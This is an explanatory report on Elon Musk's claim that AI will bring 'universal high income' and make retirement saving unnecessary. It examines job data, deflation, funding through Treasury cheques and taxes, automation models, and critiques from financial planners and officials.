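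The Straits Times reports that an AI assistant in a study published in 2025 helped customer-support staff resolve 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among beginners. The assistant was still far from replacing them. In the insurance example, a company would get the same gain if AI took over 13% of the work. If demand didn't grow, the company could manage with 13% fewer people. The assistant predates ChatGPT, so current systems probably do more.

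The Philippine industry once aimed to employ 2.5 million people across all its IT and business services by 2028, but its best case is now 2.14 million. It currently employs about 1.9 million. The economist J.C. Punongbayan calculates in The Straits Times that the old target would have required growth of 9.6% a year, compared with 3.7% in 2025. The cut may therefore have more to do with an unrealistic target than with AI. Proposed US restrictions on offshoring could also discourage hiring.

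Workers who leave call centres in middle-income countries rarely move up. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of those who change jobs reach technical support, software and similar roles, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go to other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Many of those jobs are also exposed to AI, so the same people may have to change jobs again.

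In the United States, customer-service job advertisements are about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while job advertisements overall are above theirs, according to Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market*. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects customer-service employment to fall by 5% between 2024 and 2034, as reported by Contact Center Pipeline (2025). Call centres worldwide have already lost 5% of their jobs in less than three years. Even so, at the average pace since the peak, their employment would take about 30 years to halve.

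### The order and the speed

Musk appears to be right that AI affects office work before manual work. Employment among young people has fallen in the occupations that language models can do and risen in the rest, many of which are manual. The economist Ioana Marinescu doubts Musk's timeline but agrees with the reasoning. She told Fortune (2026) that language models suit many office careers, whereas physical machines are expensive and specialized. Engineers have also been improving machines since the industrial revolution, which makes further progress harder.

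Dividing jobs into atoms and bits is too simple, though. Family therapists, social workers, lawyers and sales managers don't move heavy objects and can often work from home, yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues list their jobs as having relatively low exposure to AI because they depend on dealing with people. Bank tellers, receptionists and filing clerks have to be on site and are highly exposed. So far the jobs at risk are routine and entry-level ones, so a 23-year-old receptionist has much more reason to worry than a 50-year-old lawyer, even though both have white-collar jobs.

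These figures give no sign that half of white-collar jobs are about to disappear. If AI could already do half of them in December 2025, inertia has been very strong, since employment in the most exposed occupations was still above its 2022 level six months later. Bill Gates, who has admitted that AI is moving faster than he expected, believes nobody can really know whether it will replace workers in one year or in ten, Fortune reported. Most of the evidence also concerns chatbots that answer questions. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had been in wide use for only two quarters when the data in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* ended, so companies built around them have had little time to put pressure on their rivals.

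## How cheap production is supposed to become income for everyone

People who lose office jobs to AI would lose their wages, and Musk's universal high income is meant to make up for that, mainly through falling prices. Most of his reasoning is ordinary economics, but lower prices don't give an income to someone who has none. Musk has since proposed government cheques to provide that income.

### From cheaper labour to lower prices

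In The Singju Post's transcript, Diamandis, not Musk, says that labour will come to cost no more than "capex and electricity", meaning the machine and the power to run it. If a robot costs $30,000 and works 6,000 hours a year for three years, the purchase price comes to $1.67 an hour. If it draws half a kilowatt at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds less than 8 cents an hour, for a total of about $1.75 before repairs. An employer who pays a person $20 an hour for the same work would save over 90%.

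Customers gain only if the company passes the saving on. A product might sell for $100, of which $60 pays for labour, $30 pays for materials and $10 is profit. Once the labour is free, competition could push the price down to $40. A company without competitors could keep charging $100 and make a profit of $70. Diamandis expected profits to go "through the roof", while Musk expected prices to drop. Both can happen to some extent, but the owner and the customer would have to split the $60.

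Free labour alone can reduce prices only so far. In the United States, employees' pay and benefits make up about half of gross domestic income, which is everything earned from production. If that cost disappeared and nothing else changed, average prices would fall by about half. For prices to fall by 90%, profits, rents and the cost of equipment would have to shrink as well. Equipment would become cheaper if robots built it, as Musk expects Optimus to do one day, but rents on scarce land might not fall.

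### Output and the money supply

Musk explained the fall in prices by comparing output with the amount of money. He described prices as the ratio of output to the money supply, which is upside down, but he correctly concluded that prices fall when output grows faster than money. Economists write the relationship as the equation of exchange:

M × V = P × Y

M is the amount of money, V is its velocity (how often the average dollar is spent in a year), P is the price level and Y is the quantity of goods and services produced. If V stays the same, P changes in proportion to M divided by Y. With 7% more money and 3% more output, prices rise by about 4% (1.07 / 1.03 = 1.039). With 7% more money and 20% more output, they fall by about 11% (1.07 / 1.20 = 0.892). Economists call a general fall in prices deflation.

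In March, Musk forecast on Moonshots with Peter Diamandis that the economy would grow tenfold in ten years, which requires growth of about 26% a year. If the money supply kept growing by 7% a year, prices would fall by 80% over the decade.

Velocity can change, however. The US money supply grew by about a quarter in 2020, but consumer prices rose by little more than 1% that year because people held on to the money. Inflation came later and peaked at 9% in 2022. In a deflation, people have a reason to spend more slowly because prices will be lower next year, and slower spending pushes prices down further.

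The money supply also depends on policy. In November 2025 Musk told Indian investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast that "you simply won't be able to increase the money supply as fast" as output, Fortune (2026) reported. But a central bank can create money electronically, and the US Federal Reserve aims for 2% inflation. If output grew by 20%, it could try to let the money supply grow by about 22%. Prices would then rise slightly, and the extra output would show up as higher incomes in dollars. Japan's central bank struggled for years to raise inflation, so success isn't guaranteed. Musk predicted on Moonshots that governments would push to increase the money supply faster. To the extent they succeeded, prices would not fall, and how people fared would depend on who received the new money.

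The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy* lists the usual harms of deflation: people postpone purchases, wages stall and debts become heavier. If prices fell by 11% a year, the $1,800 a borrower pays each month on a fixed mortgage would, after five years, buy what $3,200 buys today. Deflation caused by plentiful goods is less dangerous than deflation caused by a slump. US prices fell for most of the years from the 1870s to the mid-1890s while output grew strongly, but indebted farmers still campaigned for the government to issue more money.

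Deflation also complicates Musk's argument that AI and robots will rescue the United States from its national debt. In the example above, with velocity unchanged, total income in dollars grows by 7% whether output grows by 3% or 20%. A government that taxes a fixed share of income would collect 7% more dollars in both cases and owe the same interest on its existing bonds. Cheaper goods would help the budget by reducing the cost of roads and hospitals. But a debt fixed in dollars shrinks relative to income only if income in dollars grows, which depends on the money supply.

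### What stays expensive

If half of a retiree's $4,000 monthly budget became 90% cheaper and the other half did not change, the total would fall by 45%, to $2,200. Even if the first half became free, the retiree would still need $2,000 a month. If the first half became 90% cheaper but the cost of the second half rose by 5% a year for ten years, the retiree would need about $3,460 a month, only 14% less than before.

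Some things stay expensive because nobody can make more of them. If 5,000 households want the 1,000 houses on a beach, the 1,000 highest bidders will get them however rich everyone becomes. As other goods get cheaper, people have more money left to bid for the houses, so the houses could become more expensive. Robots would help with the rest of the housing market, since they could build more cheaply and make remote land more useful. But a retiree who wants to stay in the same neighbourhood is mostly paying for the location.

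Other services are expensive because they need human time. A nursery that must have one adult for every four babies cannot double the number of babies each adult looks after. It still has to raise wages when other employers do, or its staff will leave. The economist William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s, and it helps explain why childcare has become more expensive while televisions have become cheaper. If robots took most other jobs, though, the effect could reverse, because many people would compete for the remaining work and nursery wages might fall. Parents would then pay less because nursery workers had no better job options and earned less, so cheaper childcare would not amount to universal high income.

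Lance Ulanoff argues in TechRadar's *Elon Musk's age of abundance is an AI pipe dream* that resources and energy are limited and that AI uses a great deal of both. Musk has a reasonable long-run answer on energy. He guessed on Moonshots that humanity uses roughly 1% of the energy it could use on Earth, and he wants to cover empty desert with solar panels. But when Diamandis mentioned the fear that data centres would push up consumer prices, Musk said the people who worry about this are "not entirely wrong". AI could therefore make electricity more expensive for several years before robots make it cheaper.

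The most serious difficulty is that lower prices help people in proportion to the money they have. If everything became 90% cheaper, $1,000 a month would buy what $10,000 buys now, but someone with no money still couldn't buy anything. Diamandis suggested that companies need customers who can pay, but those customers don't have to be workers, because companies can sell to one another or to the owners of other companies. An economy could grow for a long time by building robots, data centres and rockets while people without wages or property got very little.

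### "Issue people free money"

On Moonshots, Diamandis said that universal high income was "not about taxation and redistribution", and Musk agreed. Musk later said he hoped that "the government can just issue people free money". These positions are hard to reconcile, because giving people newly created money is redistribution even without a tax. The recipients can buy a larger share of that year's goods, and everybody else can buy a smaller one.

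Musk mentioned the US government's pandemic cheques and a recent payment of $1,776 to members of the military as precedents. He concluded that "nobody's going to starve", which is a much smaller promise than letting everyone have whatever they want. When Diamandis later wondered about an XPRIZE for working out universal high income, Musk asked how anyone would know whether a proposal worked, and answered, "I don't know."

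Musk became more specific in 2026. On 16 April he posted on X that federal cheques were "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI" and that they would not cause inflation, because output would grow far more than the money supply. In June he wrote that it would be "Better just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury" (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*). He repeated the idea in his July interview with The Economist and said he was fine with paying "trillions in tax". This suggests he doesn't object to redistribution through taxes, although he didn't make taxes part of the plan.

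On 22 September, *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* (Barrington, 2026) contrasted Musk's July call for Treasury cheques with his earlier campaign to cut federal spending. Musk had given no amount, eligibility rules, source of funding or timetable. Barrington also recalled that in February 2025 the Trump administration considered paying households a fifth of the savings from DOGE, Musk's cost-cutting department. Each household would have received up to $5,000, but only if DOGE had saved $2 trillion. The payments never became law.

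Musk's idea is different from President Trump's promise on 9 September to send Americans $5,000 each if Republicans won the November elections. Barrow, Mascaro and Boak (2026) reported in *Trump wants to send Americans money* that paying 270 million adults would cost more than $1.3 trillion, with the annual deficit already approaching $1.8 trillion. Irwin (2026) warned in *The macroeconomics of $5K checks* that borrowing about a trillion dollars for such payments would risk overheating the economy. The warning also applies to Musk's cheques if they are sent before robots have greatly increased production, because his argument about inflation works only once output is growing very fast.

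Musk's critics concentrated on this point. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, Widerquist (2026) accepted that output might outgrow the money supply but called it naive to rely on this every year. Once poorer people spend more, wealthier people may have to spend less to keep prices stable, and Widerquist thinks a well-aimed tax is the best way to reduce their spending. The Indian economist Sanjeev Sanyal warned that the payments could bankrupt governments, according to Particle's *Musk Calls for 'Universal High Income' Checks to Offset AI Job Losses*. Inflation is the more realistic danger for the United States, because it borrows in a currency it can create. According to Il Foglio's *Elon Musk's version* (2026), The Economist's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, raised that danger in July, and Musk replied that deflation would be the problem. Il Foglio objects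 that he skips the transition, when some jobs have gone and the owners of AI models, chips and robots are accumulating wealth and power.

Under Musk's theory, the Treasury could hand out roughly $4.4 trillion in a year when output grew by 20%. The broad US money supply was about $22 trillion at the end of 2025, and if money changed hands at the same rate, the supply could also grow by 20% without raising prices. Divided among 270 million adults, that is about $16,300 each, which is close to the official poverty line for a person living alone. At 3% growth, it would be about $2,400. Even these amounts would be possible only if banks created no new money, and in practice banks create most of it when they make loans. Printing money could therefore pay for a modest basic income in a boom, but not for a high income.

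Taxes could pay for much more if Musk's growth forecast came true. The US economy produces over $30 trillion a year. If it became ten times as large, a fifth of its output would give every adult more than $220,000 a year at today's prices. Musk is right that extreme growth would make such payments affordable, but the government would still have to collect the money from the people and companies that owned the machines.

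### Basic income or a share of the capital

Widerquist regards universal high income as little more than a new name for universal basic income. The two differ mainly in size, and perhaps in how the state would pay for them. Basic income has at least been tried. Smith (2026), in *Elon Musk Has a Point on the AI Economy*, describes a two-year pilot for more than 100 low-income residents of a Californian city under its mayor, Michael Tubbs. Cities in 35 states followed, and Republicans then tried to ban such programmes. Fortune (2026) reports that Britain's investment minister, Jason Stockwood, told the Financial Times that the government is considering a basic income for workers in areas where many jobs are exposed to AI.

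A pilot can show how people behave when they receive money, but not what happens to prices when everyone receives it or how a country pays for it after wages have disappeared. Payments to more than 100 people in one city could not affect national prices, and taxpayers with jobs were still funding public services there.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used to support basic income but now prefers giving people ownership. Rajan (2026), in *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*, quotes him as wanting people to have "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates", so that they benefit as it becomes more valuable. The two approaches can pay out the same amount in any one year, since a public fund that owns a third of all companies and distributes its share of the profits gives people as much as a basic income funded by a one-third tax on profits.

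A basic income lasts only if each new parliament or Congress keeps paying it, whereas a shareholder has a legal claim and can vote on how the company behaves. But people can sell their shares or lose money on the wrong company, while a tax collects from whichever companies turn out to be profitable. A government that wants to buy shares for its citizens should do so before profits soar, because they would cost far more afterwards.

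Alaska's state fund invests oil revenue and pays every eligible resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. Politicians decide the amount, and since 2016 they have often set it below what the traditional formula would have provided. Public ownership therefore doesn't fully protect the payments from politics, though the fund itself would be difficult to abolish.

### What economists' models predict

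In economists' simplest model of machines that can do all work, a robot is a perfect substitute for a worker, so output depends on the total number of workers and robots. Suppose each robot earns half its purchase price a year, its owner reinvests 40% of the earnings in more robots, and 10% of robots wear out each year. The number of robots then grows by 10% a year (0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1). If each robot earns 90% of its price, growth rises to 26%, the rate Musk needs for a tenfold increase in ten years.

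If robots and people do equal amounts of work at the start, people earn half of all income, so the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, is 50%. After ten years of 26% annual growth, there are ten times as many robots, and the labour share is one eleventh, or 9%. In this model, wages do not fall, because each worker still produces as much as before, but workers become much poorer compared with the owners of robots.

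That result holds only if no scarce input limits what robots can produce. If production also needs land, and land earns a fifth of all income, each additional robot adds a little less output than the previous one. With the other assumptions unchanged, wages fall by 29% over the ten years, while landowners and robot owners gain.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies a more realistic version in which tasks differ in complexity and machines learn the simple ones first. Wages can keep rising forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if machines can eventually do everything people can. Wages can fall even before that point if automation moves faster than investment in new equipment, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. Scarce resources that nobody can reproduce, such as land, make the fall worse.

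*We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers can perform all economically valuable work and that computing power keeps expanding. Under those assumptions, wages approach the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income approaches zero. People might still have jobs, but the economy would grow almost as fast without them.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that an essential step that resists automation can slow growth across the whole economy, even when machines do nearly everything else. Such a step also keeps labour's share of income up, because people who do scarce and necessary work can charge more for it.

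Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, made a far lower forecast than any of these. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would take on within ten years (4.6%) by the average saving on each (about 14%), which gives a productivity gain of less than 0.7% over the decade. The method is sound for small changes, but the inputs came from studies of early chatbots, and AI has improved so much since 2024 that the estimate now looks too low. If AI took on half of all tasks and halved their cost, the same calculation would give a gain of 25%, which is still far from a tenfold economy.

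The models therefore support Musk's claim about growth if machines can do everything, including the physical work, but not his idea that the benefits would reach everyone through prices. Under full automation, nearly all income goes to the owners of machines, land and other capital, and people who own nothing depend on transfers.

### The US economy in 2026

Prices are still rising overall. The US Social Security Administration will increase state pensions by 3.6% for 2027, compared with 2.8% for 2026. The law ties this adjustment to a consumer price index for workers, which was 3.6% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. A retiree on $2,000 a month will get another $72 a month. Barrow and colleagues link part of the recent inflation to the war with Iran, which has made petrol more expensive, so AI is not to blame for all of it.

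Growth is strong by recent standards. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to the government's revised estimate, which Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. At that pace, the economy would take 55 years to grow tenfold. Part of the growth came from investment in AI itself. A new data centre adds to output while people are building it, whether or not its chips later prove useful. The growth rate is therefore weak evidence of what AI can produce.

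Productivity is a better test, because Musk's argument requires each hour of human work to yield much more. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, found that output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, a rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. Output per hour would take 33 years to double at that rate. Musk had said on Moonshots that productivity was already "improving dramatically" and that output might soon grow at a high double-digit rate.

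Musk also warned on the podcast that economists measure output badly. He told a joke about two economists who pay each other $100 to eat something disgusting, adding $200 to the economy. The criticism is fair, and it also explains how the statistics could miss some benefits of AI. If a free chatbot replaces a $200 consultation with a lawyer, measured output may fall even though the client is better off. Such gains don't provide the income people need for expenses such as rent.

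The labour share has fallen, as the models of automation predict. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. AI is unlikely to be the main reason, because the share was about 58% in 1970 and most of the decline happened before ChatGPT. Each further percentage point that workers lose is worth over $300 billion a year, or more than $1,100 per adult, and goes mostly to the owners of capital. That is a quarter of what Trump's cheques would have cost, and no law yet exists to redistribute any of it.

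## How financial planners and officials responded to the savings advice

Nobody yet receives the universal high income Musk predicts, so Americans who stop saving would have to live mainly on Social Security, the US state pension. The financial planners who commented on his advice told people to keep saving. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent agreed with Musk but gave a different timeline. He was also promoting savings accounts for children.

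### What American retirees live on

The average retired worker gets about $2,095 a month from Social Security, and this will rise to about $2,170 in 2027, according to Terzo (2026), in *Elon Musk, Worth More Than $900 Billion*. Most people on Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, pay a monthly premium of $202.90, which leaves about $1,892 for rent, food and everything else. Terzo also reports that 66% of retirees call Social Security their primary source of income, while only 36% of workers expect it to be a major one. Workers may be overestimating their savings or doubting that the state will pay.

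Private savings are modest. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, about 54% of families had a retirement account, and the median balance among them was about $87,000. By a common rule of thumb, a retiree can withdraw 4% a year, or about $290 a month from the median balance. Account holders aged 55 to 64 had a median balance of $185,000, which would allow about $620 a month.

Many households also lack money for emergencies. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites another Federal Reserve survey in which 55% of adults had three months of expenses set aside, down from 59% in 2021. Fewer than half said their savings could cover an expense of $2,000 or more. Both figures are rough, since they are hard to reconcile when three months of expenses usually come to far more than $2,000.

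Social Security pays pensions mostly out of current payroll taxes and draws on a trust fund for the rest. In June the programme's trustees projected that the retirement fund would run out in 2032, according to Raw Story's *Bessent says Americans won't need retirement savings* (2026). Taxes would then cover only 78% of benefits unless Congress acted. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for smaller deficits, assumes a 24% cut and puts the average loss at about $500 a month. That is more than the median account could provide at the 4% rate. The cut would also come at least three years before the earliest date when Musk expects savings to stop mattering.

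Congress may well prevent the cut in Social Security benefits. In 1983, Congress raised taxes and reduced future benefits when the fund was within months of running out. But a worker who stops saving now is relying on Congress to act again, as well as on Musk's prediction being right.

### Doubts about the forecast

The first objections came within days of the podcast. Dean Anderson, founder of the New Zealand investment company Kernel Wealth, called Musk's suggestion poor advice and a major risk for most people, according to RNZ's *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?* (2026). The Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn’t a Retirement Strategy* (2026) summarizes a February article in the trade paper Pensions & Investments in which Olivia Mitchell, a professor at the Wharton business school, called the advice risky and potentially damaging.

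Eric Mangold, the founder of Argosy Wealth Management, argued in GOBankingRates' *Elon Musk Says You Don’t Need To Worry About Saving for Retirement* that nobody can predict the future, and that a person who trusts a forecast for many years could reach retirement with nothing.

Other planners appealed to history. Conor Kelly, an adviser at Prime Capital Financial and a self-described Musk fan, said people have used some form of money for as far back as civilization can be traced. "It's hard to imagine money simply disappearing in our near-term future," he said in an extract published by his firm. This answers Musk's claim that money will become irrelevant better than it answers his advice on saving, because money could survive and a retiree could still need very little of it if goods became cheap enough. Dan Galli, a planner in Massachusetts, recalled that the futuristic promises of his childhood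 had come only partly true in sixty years. His point is more relevant to the savings advice, which depends on how soon change comes as well as on its direction.

Kelly and Galli gave their comments to the journalist Kerry Hannon for a Yahoo Finance column of 5 May, before Musk's October post. *Retraite* (Noude, 2026) quoted them in the Beninese newspaper La Nouvelle Tribune on 2 November. The new criticism in late October came mainly from journalists such as Terzo and Dellinger.

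Bloomberg columnist Allison Schrager developed the argument furthest, in a January column that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished. Schrager is an AI optimist and considers two good outcomes likely. In one, AI resembles railways, the telegraph and electricity, which transformed daily life while growth averaged just under 2% between 1850 and 1929. Share prices would rise, but not enough to make up for not having saved, and retirees would still have to pay human carers.

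In Schrager's other good outcome, AI speeds up innovation and might cure cancer. People would then live longer and need money for more years. Carers would also earn more, because AI could not do their work. If AI disappoints investors, share prices could fall for years and the government would collect less tax, so the need to save would be obvious. Schrager grants that Musk would be right if AI killed everyone, but doesn't think anyone should plan for retirement on that basis.

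Schrager's second outcome is less extreme than Musk's prediction. Schrager assumes that people will still want human carers, since growing old among robots "sounds pretty grim". People may want humans for company and conversation, but many might prefer a robot to a stranger for help in the bathroom. If robots did most of the lifting, washing and cooking, a retiree could pay for a few hours of human company a week instead of full-time care. A longer life would still cost more money, but less than Schrager expects.

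### Who would get the gains

Ted Jenkin, who has given financial advice for almost 35 years, wrote on Fox News that Musk's plan requires the technology to arrive on schedule, its gains to spread widely, and governments to adapt smoothly. If each condition had a 70% chance of being met and they were independent, all three would be met only about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). The conditions are linked, since a government in a booming economy could more easily afford to help. But Jenkin is right that success in AI research would meet only the first condition.

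Kaveh Vahdat, who runs the AI company RiseAngle, told GOBankingRates that AI could surpass humanity's collective intelligence by 2030, but he still rejected the savings advice. He compared the advice to saying that nobody needs to save because the United States has a GDP of $30 trillion and many billionaires. He saw "zero headway" from the leading AI companies on sharing the wealth.

That charge is now slightly out of date. InternetUA reports that Anthropic has decided to put a large part of its shares into a charitable fund. Musk has promised to give every child in the United States one share in SpaceX, which is odd given his view that long-term saving is pointless. It is not clear whether he will do it, and one share would not support anyone in old age.

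Danny Ray, who founded the insurance business PinnacleQuote, told GOBankingRates that automation might make gadgets and clothes cheaper without making health care free or housing affordable. Whether a retirement is comfortable depends on those last two expenses. Ray added that even a cheap service helps only people who are allowed to use it, which depends on the law and on who controls the technology.

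### The years before abundance

Jenkin's most practical worry was that people would put off saving. He wrote that a 40-year-old who stopped for ten years could miss out on hundreds of thousands of dollars. If she had been saving $500 a month, earned 5% a year above inflation, and started again at 50, she would have about $180,000 less at 67 than if she had never stopped. At $600 a month the loss passes $200,000, so Jenkin's figure is reasonable for someone who saves a fairly large amount. She would turn 67 in 2053, eight years after the latest date Musk gave, and if he was wrong, she could not get back the ten years of saving she had missed.

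Pam Krueger, whose company Wealthramp matches people with advisers, acknowledged in Hannon's column that AI and automation were already lowering some costs. But she asked why, if she believed Musk, she shouldn't empty her 401(k), a US workplace retirement account, and spend it all. Musk's forecast does not imply that she should, since she would still need money until the abundance he predicted arrived. Withdrawals before age 59½ also usually incur a 10% penalty on top of income tax.

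The forecast matters for when to claim Social Security, a decision most retirees face. Terzo notes that claiming at 62 instead of 70 reduces the monthly payment by $1,080 for life. Under current rules, that gap corresponds to about $1,400 a month at 62 or $2,480 at 70. A 62-year-old who claims now would collect about $134,000 before turning 70, and someone who waited would need a little over ten years to catch up. Waiting therefore pays off only from about age 80, or around 2044 for someone who is 62 today.

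Claiming early is the better choice if Musk is right and money stops mattering by 2040, but if he is wrong, someone who claimed early will be short $1,080 a month in their eighties, when they can no longer go back to work. Terzo reasonably advises readers to pay more attention to their claiming age than to any forecast about AI.

### Advice from a man who can afford to be wrong

Nicholas Juhle, the chief investment officer of Greenleaf Trust, said it was easy and irresponsible for someone with a net worth of nearly $800 billion to make such a statement. GOBankingRates carries the quotation, while Greenleaf Trust's *Elon Musk Says You Don’t Need To Worry About Saving for Retirement* (2026) credits Yahoo Finance, so GOBankingRates and Yahoo Finance probably ran the same article. Hannon, Jenkin and Krueger made similar remarks about Musk's fortune. Dellinger was the harshest, suggesting Musk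 knows that a failed forecast would not affect him but would leave his followers in poverty in old age.

Musk is rich enough to lose nothing if his savings advice is bad, so his confidence should count for less than that of someone who has staked a pension on the same forecast. His wealth has no bearing on whether robots will make goods cheap. People who took his advice would depend more than anyone on Social Security, which, according to Gizmodo's *World's Richest Man Says Don't Bother Saving for Retirement*, Musk has called a Ponzi scheme and pushed to cut.

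Dellinger asked why Musk would go to court over a pay package worth $139 billion if he expected abundance. The court fight is weaker evidence that he doubts his prediction than it looks, because the package consists of rights to Tesla shares, which carry votes. Musk could want them for control of the company even if he expected money to lose its importance.

Some of the critics also have a financial interest in people saving. Adam Bergman, who calls Musk's advice potentially dangerous in GOBankingRates' *Elon Musk Claims AI Will End Retirement Saving*, founded IRA Financial, which sells retirement accounts. Anderson's company manages investments, and many advisers charge a percentage of their clients' savings, so they would earn less if people stopped saving. But Schrager, who has no accounts to sell, also advises people to keep saving. So does Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican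 whose disclosed fortune of up to $293 million would let him risk not saving as easily as Musk can.

### Bessent's endorsement

On 27 July the Fox News host Sean Hannity asked Bessent whether he believed wealth from AI would make traditional retirement savings unnecessary. Raw Story quotes the reply: "I do, but I think I would change the timeline." Bessent praised Musk's record as an inventor and investor and said Musk was "normally early" because he saw things nobody else did. He also said a quarter of the jobs that exist in 2026 did not exist in 2000.

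Bessent gave no new date and does not appear to have clarified the remark since. If Musk normally predicts things too early, Bessent presumably expects the abundance to come after 2045. His agreement would then be little reassurance to people now over 45, since they would reach 65 before it arrived.

The statistic about new jobs supports a different forecast from Musk's. Bessent had earlier rejected Musk's idea that work would become optional, saying on Fox News, "I think there's always going to be work." Stocktwits' *Bessent Disagrees With Musk’s ‘Optional Work’ Future* reports his reasoning that higher productivity has always led to more jobs. A country can have both plentiful goods and plentiful jobs. But if people keep earning wages, they can also keep saving, and Bessent's argument is no reason for them to stop.

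The US government was meanwhile encouraging people to save more. In February, President Trump announced a plan to offer retirement accounts to the 54 million adults who have no plan through an employer. Fortune (2026) reported that economists estimate such a scheme would help the poorest quarter of Americans save between $138,000 and $610,000. Teresa Ghilarducci, an economist at The New School, said that workers who had never had such a plan had good reason to be suspicious of it.

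Bessent promoted the Trump accounts for children. Musk had told donors to these accounts in December that nobody would need savings. Bessent complained that people who work at successful companies may gain nothing when the companies' share prices rise. The Treasury puts $1,000 into the account of each child born from 2025 to 2028, and families, friends and employers can add up to $5,000 a year, according to Fortune (2026). The oldest of these children will turn 18 in 2043, near the end of the period in which Musk expects savings to become useless. The programme makes sense only if money still matters then, so it fits Bessent's later timeline better than Musk's.

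The Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington, warned that the accounts would mostly benefit families who are already wealthy. At 5% annual growth, a child whose family adds nothing will have about $2,400 at 18, while one whose family adds the full $5,000 every year will have about $143,000. That gap will matter more if owning capital becomes more important than earning wages, as economic models of full automation predict.

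Bessent is also relying on growth to rescue Social Security. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *10,000 Boomers a day, $39 trillion in debt, and no benefit cuts* that Bessent promised in June that older Americans would neither pay more tax nor receive less. Schrager likewise expects an AI boom to bring in enough tax to ease the government's debts. But Social Security depends mainly on a tax on wages. If AI raises profits while wages stagnate, the trust fund would gain little even from rapid growth, unless Congress paid pensions from other taxes. Raw Story notes that the trustees have already blamed part of the worse outlook on a 2025 tax law that reduced the fund's income.

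### The reaction in Washington

Bessent found little support among politicians. Raw Story could not find a senator who shared the prediction (*'Delusional'*, 2026). Ricketts recommended that Americans "still plan for retirement" using their retirement accounts. John Boozman of Arkansas had no idea what Musk and Bessent were talking about.

Josh Hawley of Missouri said he had seen no evidence that AI was creating jobs and raising wages, and that he would be satisfied if it "didn't take all the jobs". Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner have proposed a law to collect data on the jobs AI creates and destroys. All three doubters are Republicans, like the president Bessent serves, so party loyalty doesn't explain their answers.

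Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was visiting senators that week, said of the prediction, "I don't think that's right." Altman is a rival of Musk's and may enjoy contradicting him, but he also has more reason than most people to promote what AI will do for ordinary households, and he still would not tell them to stop saving.

### Optimists who would change what they own

Some people think AI should affect a financial plan, but they draw the opposite conclusion from Musk. Schrager has bet on AI by owning an index fund, which holds shares in many companies and so gains if AI makes American business more profitable. Kelly told Hannon that abundance from AI would make scarce things, such as property, more valuable. On that view, a person who expects Musk to be right should buy more assets before everyone else wants them.

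If the optimists were wrong and AI companies' data centres failed to pay off, an index fund would lose value because it already has a lot of money in those companies. Property in sought-after places might hold its value better. Neither Schrager nor Kelly suggested saving less.

### Whether anyone has stopped saving

No published survey or account data appears to show that people have saved less because of Musk. The closest example is the joke about "questionable financial decisions" that prompted his October post.

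Any effect of Musk's advice on saving would be hard to detect, because families also cut their contributions when petrol or rent goes up, and withdraw retirement money to pay medical bills or avoid eviction. A fall in saving during 2026 would therefore prove little by itself. Researchers would have to ask people why they changed their plans, or compare workers who believe Musk's forecast with similar workers who don't, before and after the podcast.

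In an October headline, Fortune reported Trump accounts for nearly 70 million children but added that parents have to claim them first, so the total is also a poor measure of how many families have decided to save.

Musk blames inertia for keeping people in office jobs, but it probably also protects their retirement savings. Many US employers automatically enrol new staff in a 401(k), and federal law now requires most new plans to do so. Workers in these plans keep saving if they hear Musk's advice and do nothing. The advice is more dangerous for the 54 million adults without an employer's plan, because they have to make the effort to start saving.

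## Whether the advice to stop saving follows from the forecast

Musk's advice to stop saving could be bad even if his forecast has a good chance of coming true, because a saver would still need her savings if he is wrong. How much she should save depends less on when AGI arrives than on how poor she would be if the abundance he predicts never came, and whether she would get a share of it if it did.

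### The cost of waiting

A worker who saves $500 a month and earns 5% a year above inflation has about $203,000 after 20 years. If she waits ten years to see whether Musk is right and then starts saving the same amount, she has about $77,000. Of the $126,000 difference, $60,000 is money she never paid in and could spend, and $66,000 is growth she missed. To reach $203,000 in the remaining ten years, she would have to save about $1,314 a month.

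Someone who puts off saving also needs a wage to catch up later. Varghese (2026) points out in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?* that people have to choose how much to save while they are still earning, years before they know what rent or care will cost in retirement. Varghese imagines a household in the Gulf whose bills fall by 100 dirhams a month thanks to AI, while its pay falls by 400 because an employer offers fewer shifts. Musk's forecast makes this more likely, since he expects AI to take over office work before robots make most goods cheap. Someone who waits until 2036 to save could find that she has lost her job and her rent hasn't fallen.

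### A saver with two possible futures

Saving too much is also a mistake, and a simple model can help weigh it against saving too little. In the model, a woman's adult life has two equal periods, work and retirement. She earns 100 while working. In retirement she receives 300 if there is abundance and 30 if there isn't, which is roughly what a basic pension might provide. She thinks abundance has probability *p*. She saves an amount *s* while working and gets the same amount back in retirement.

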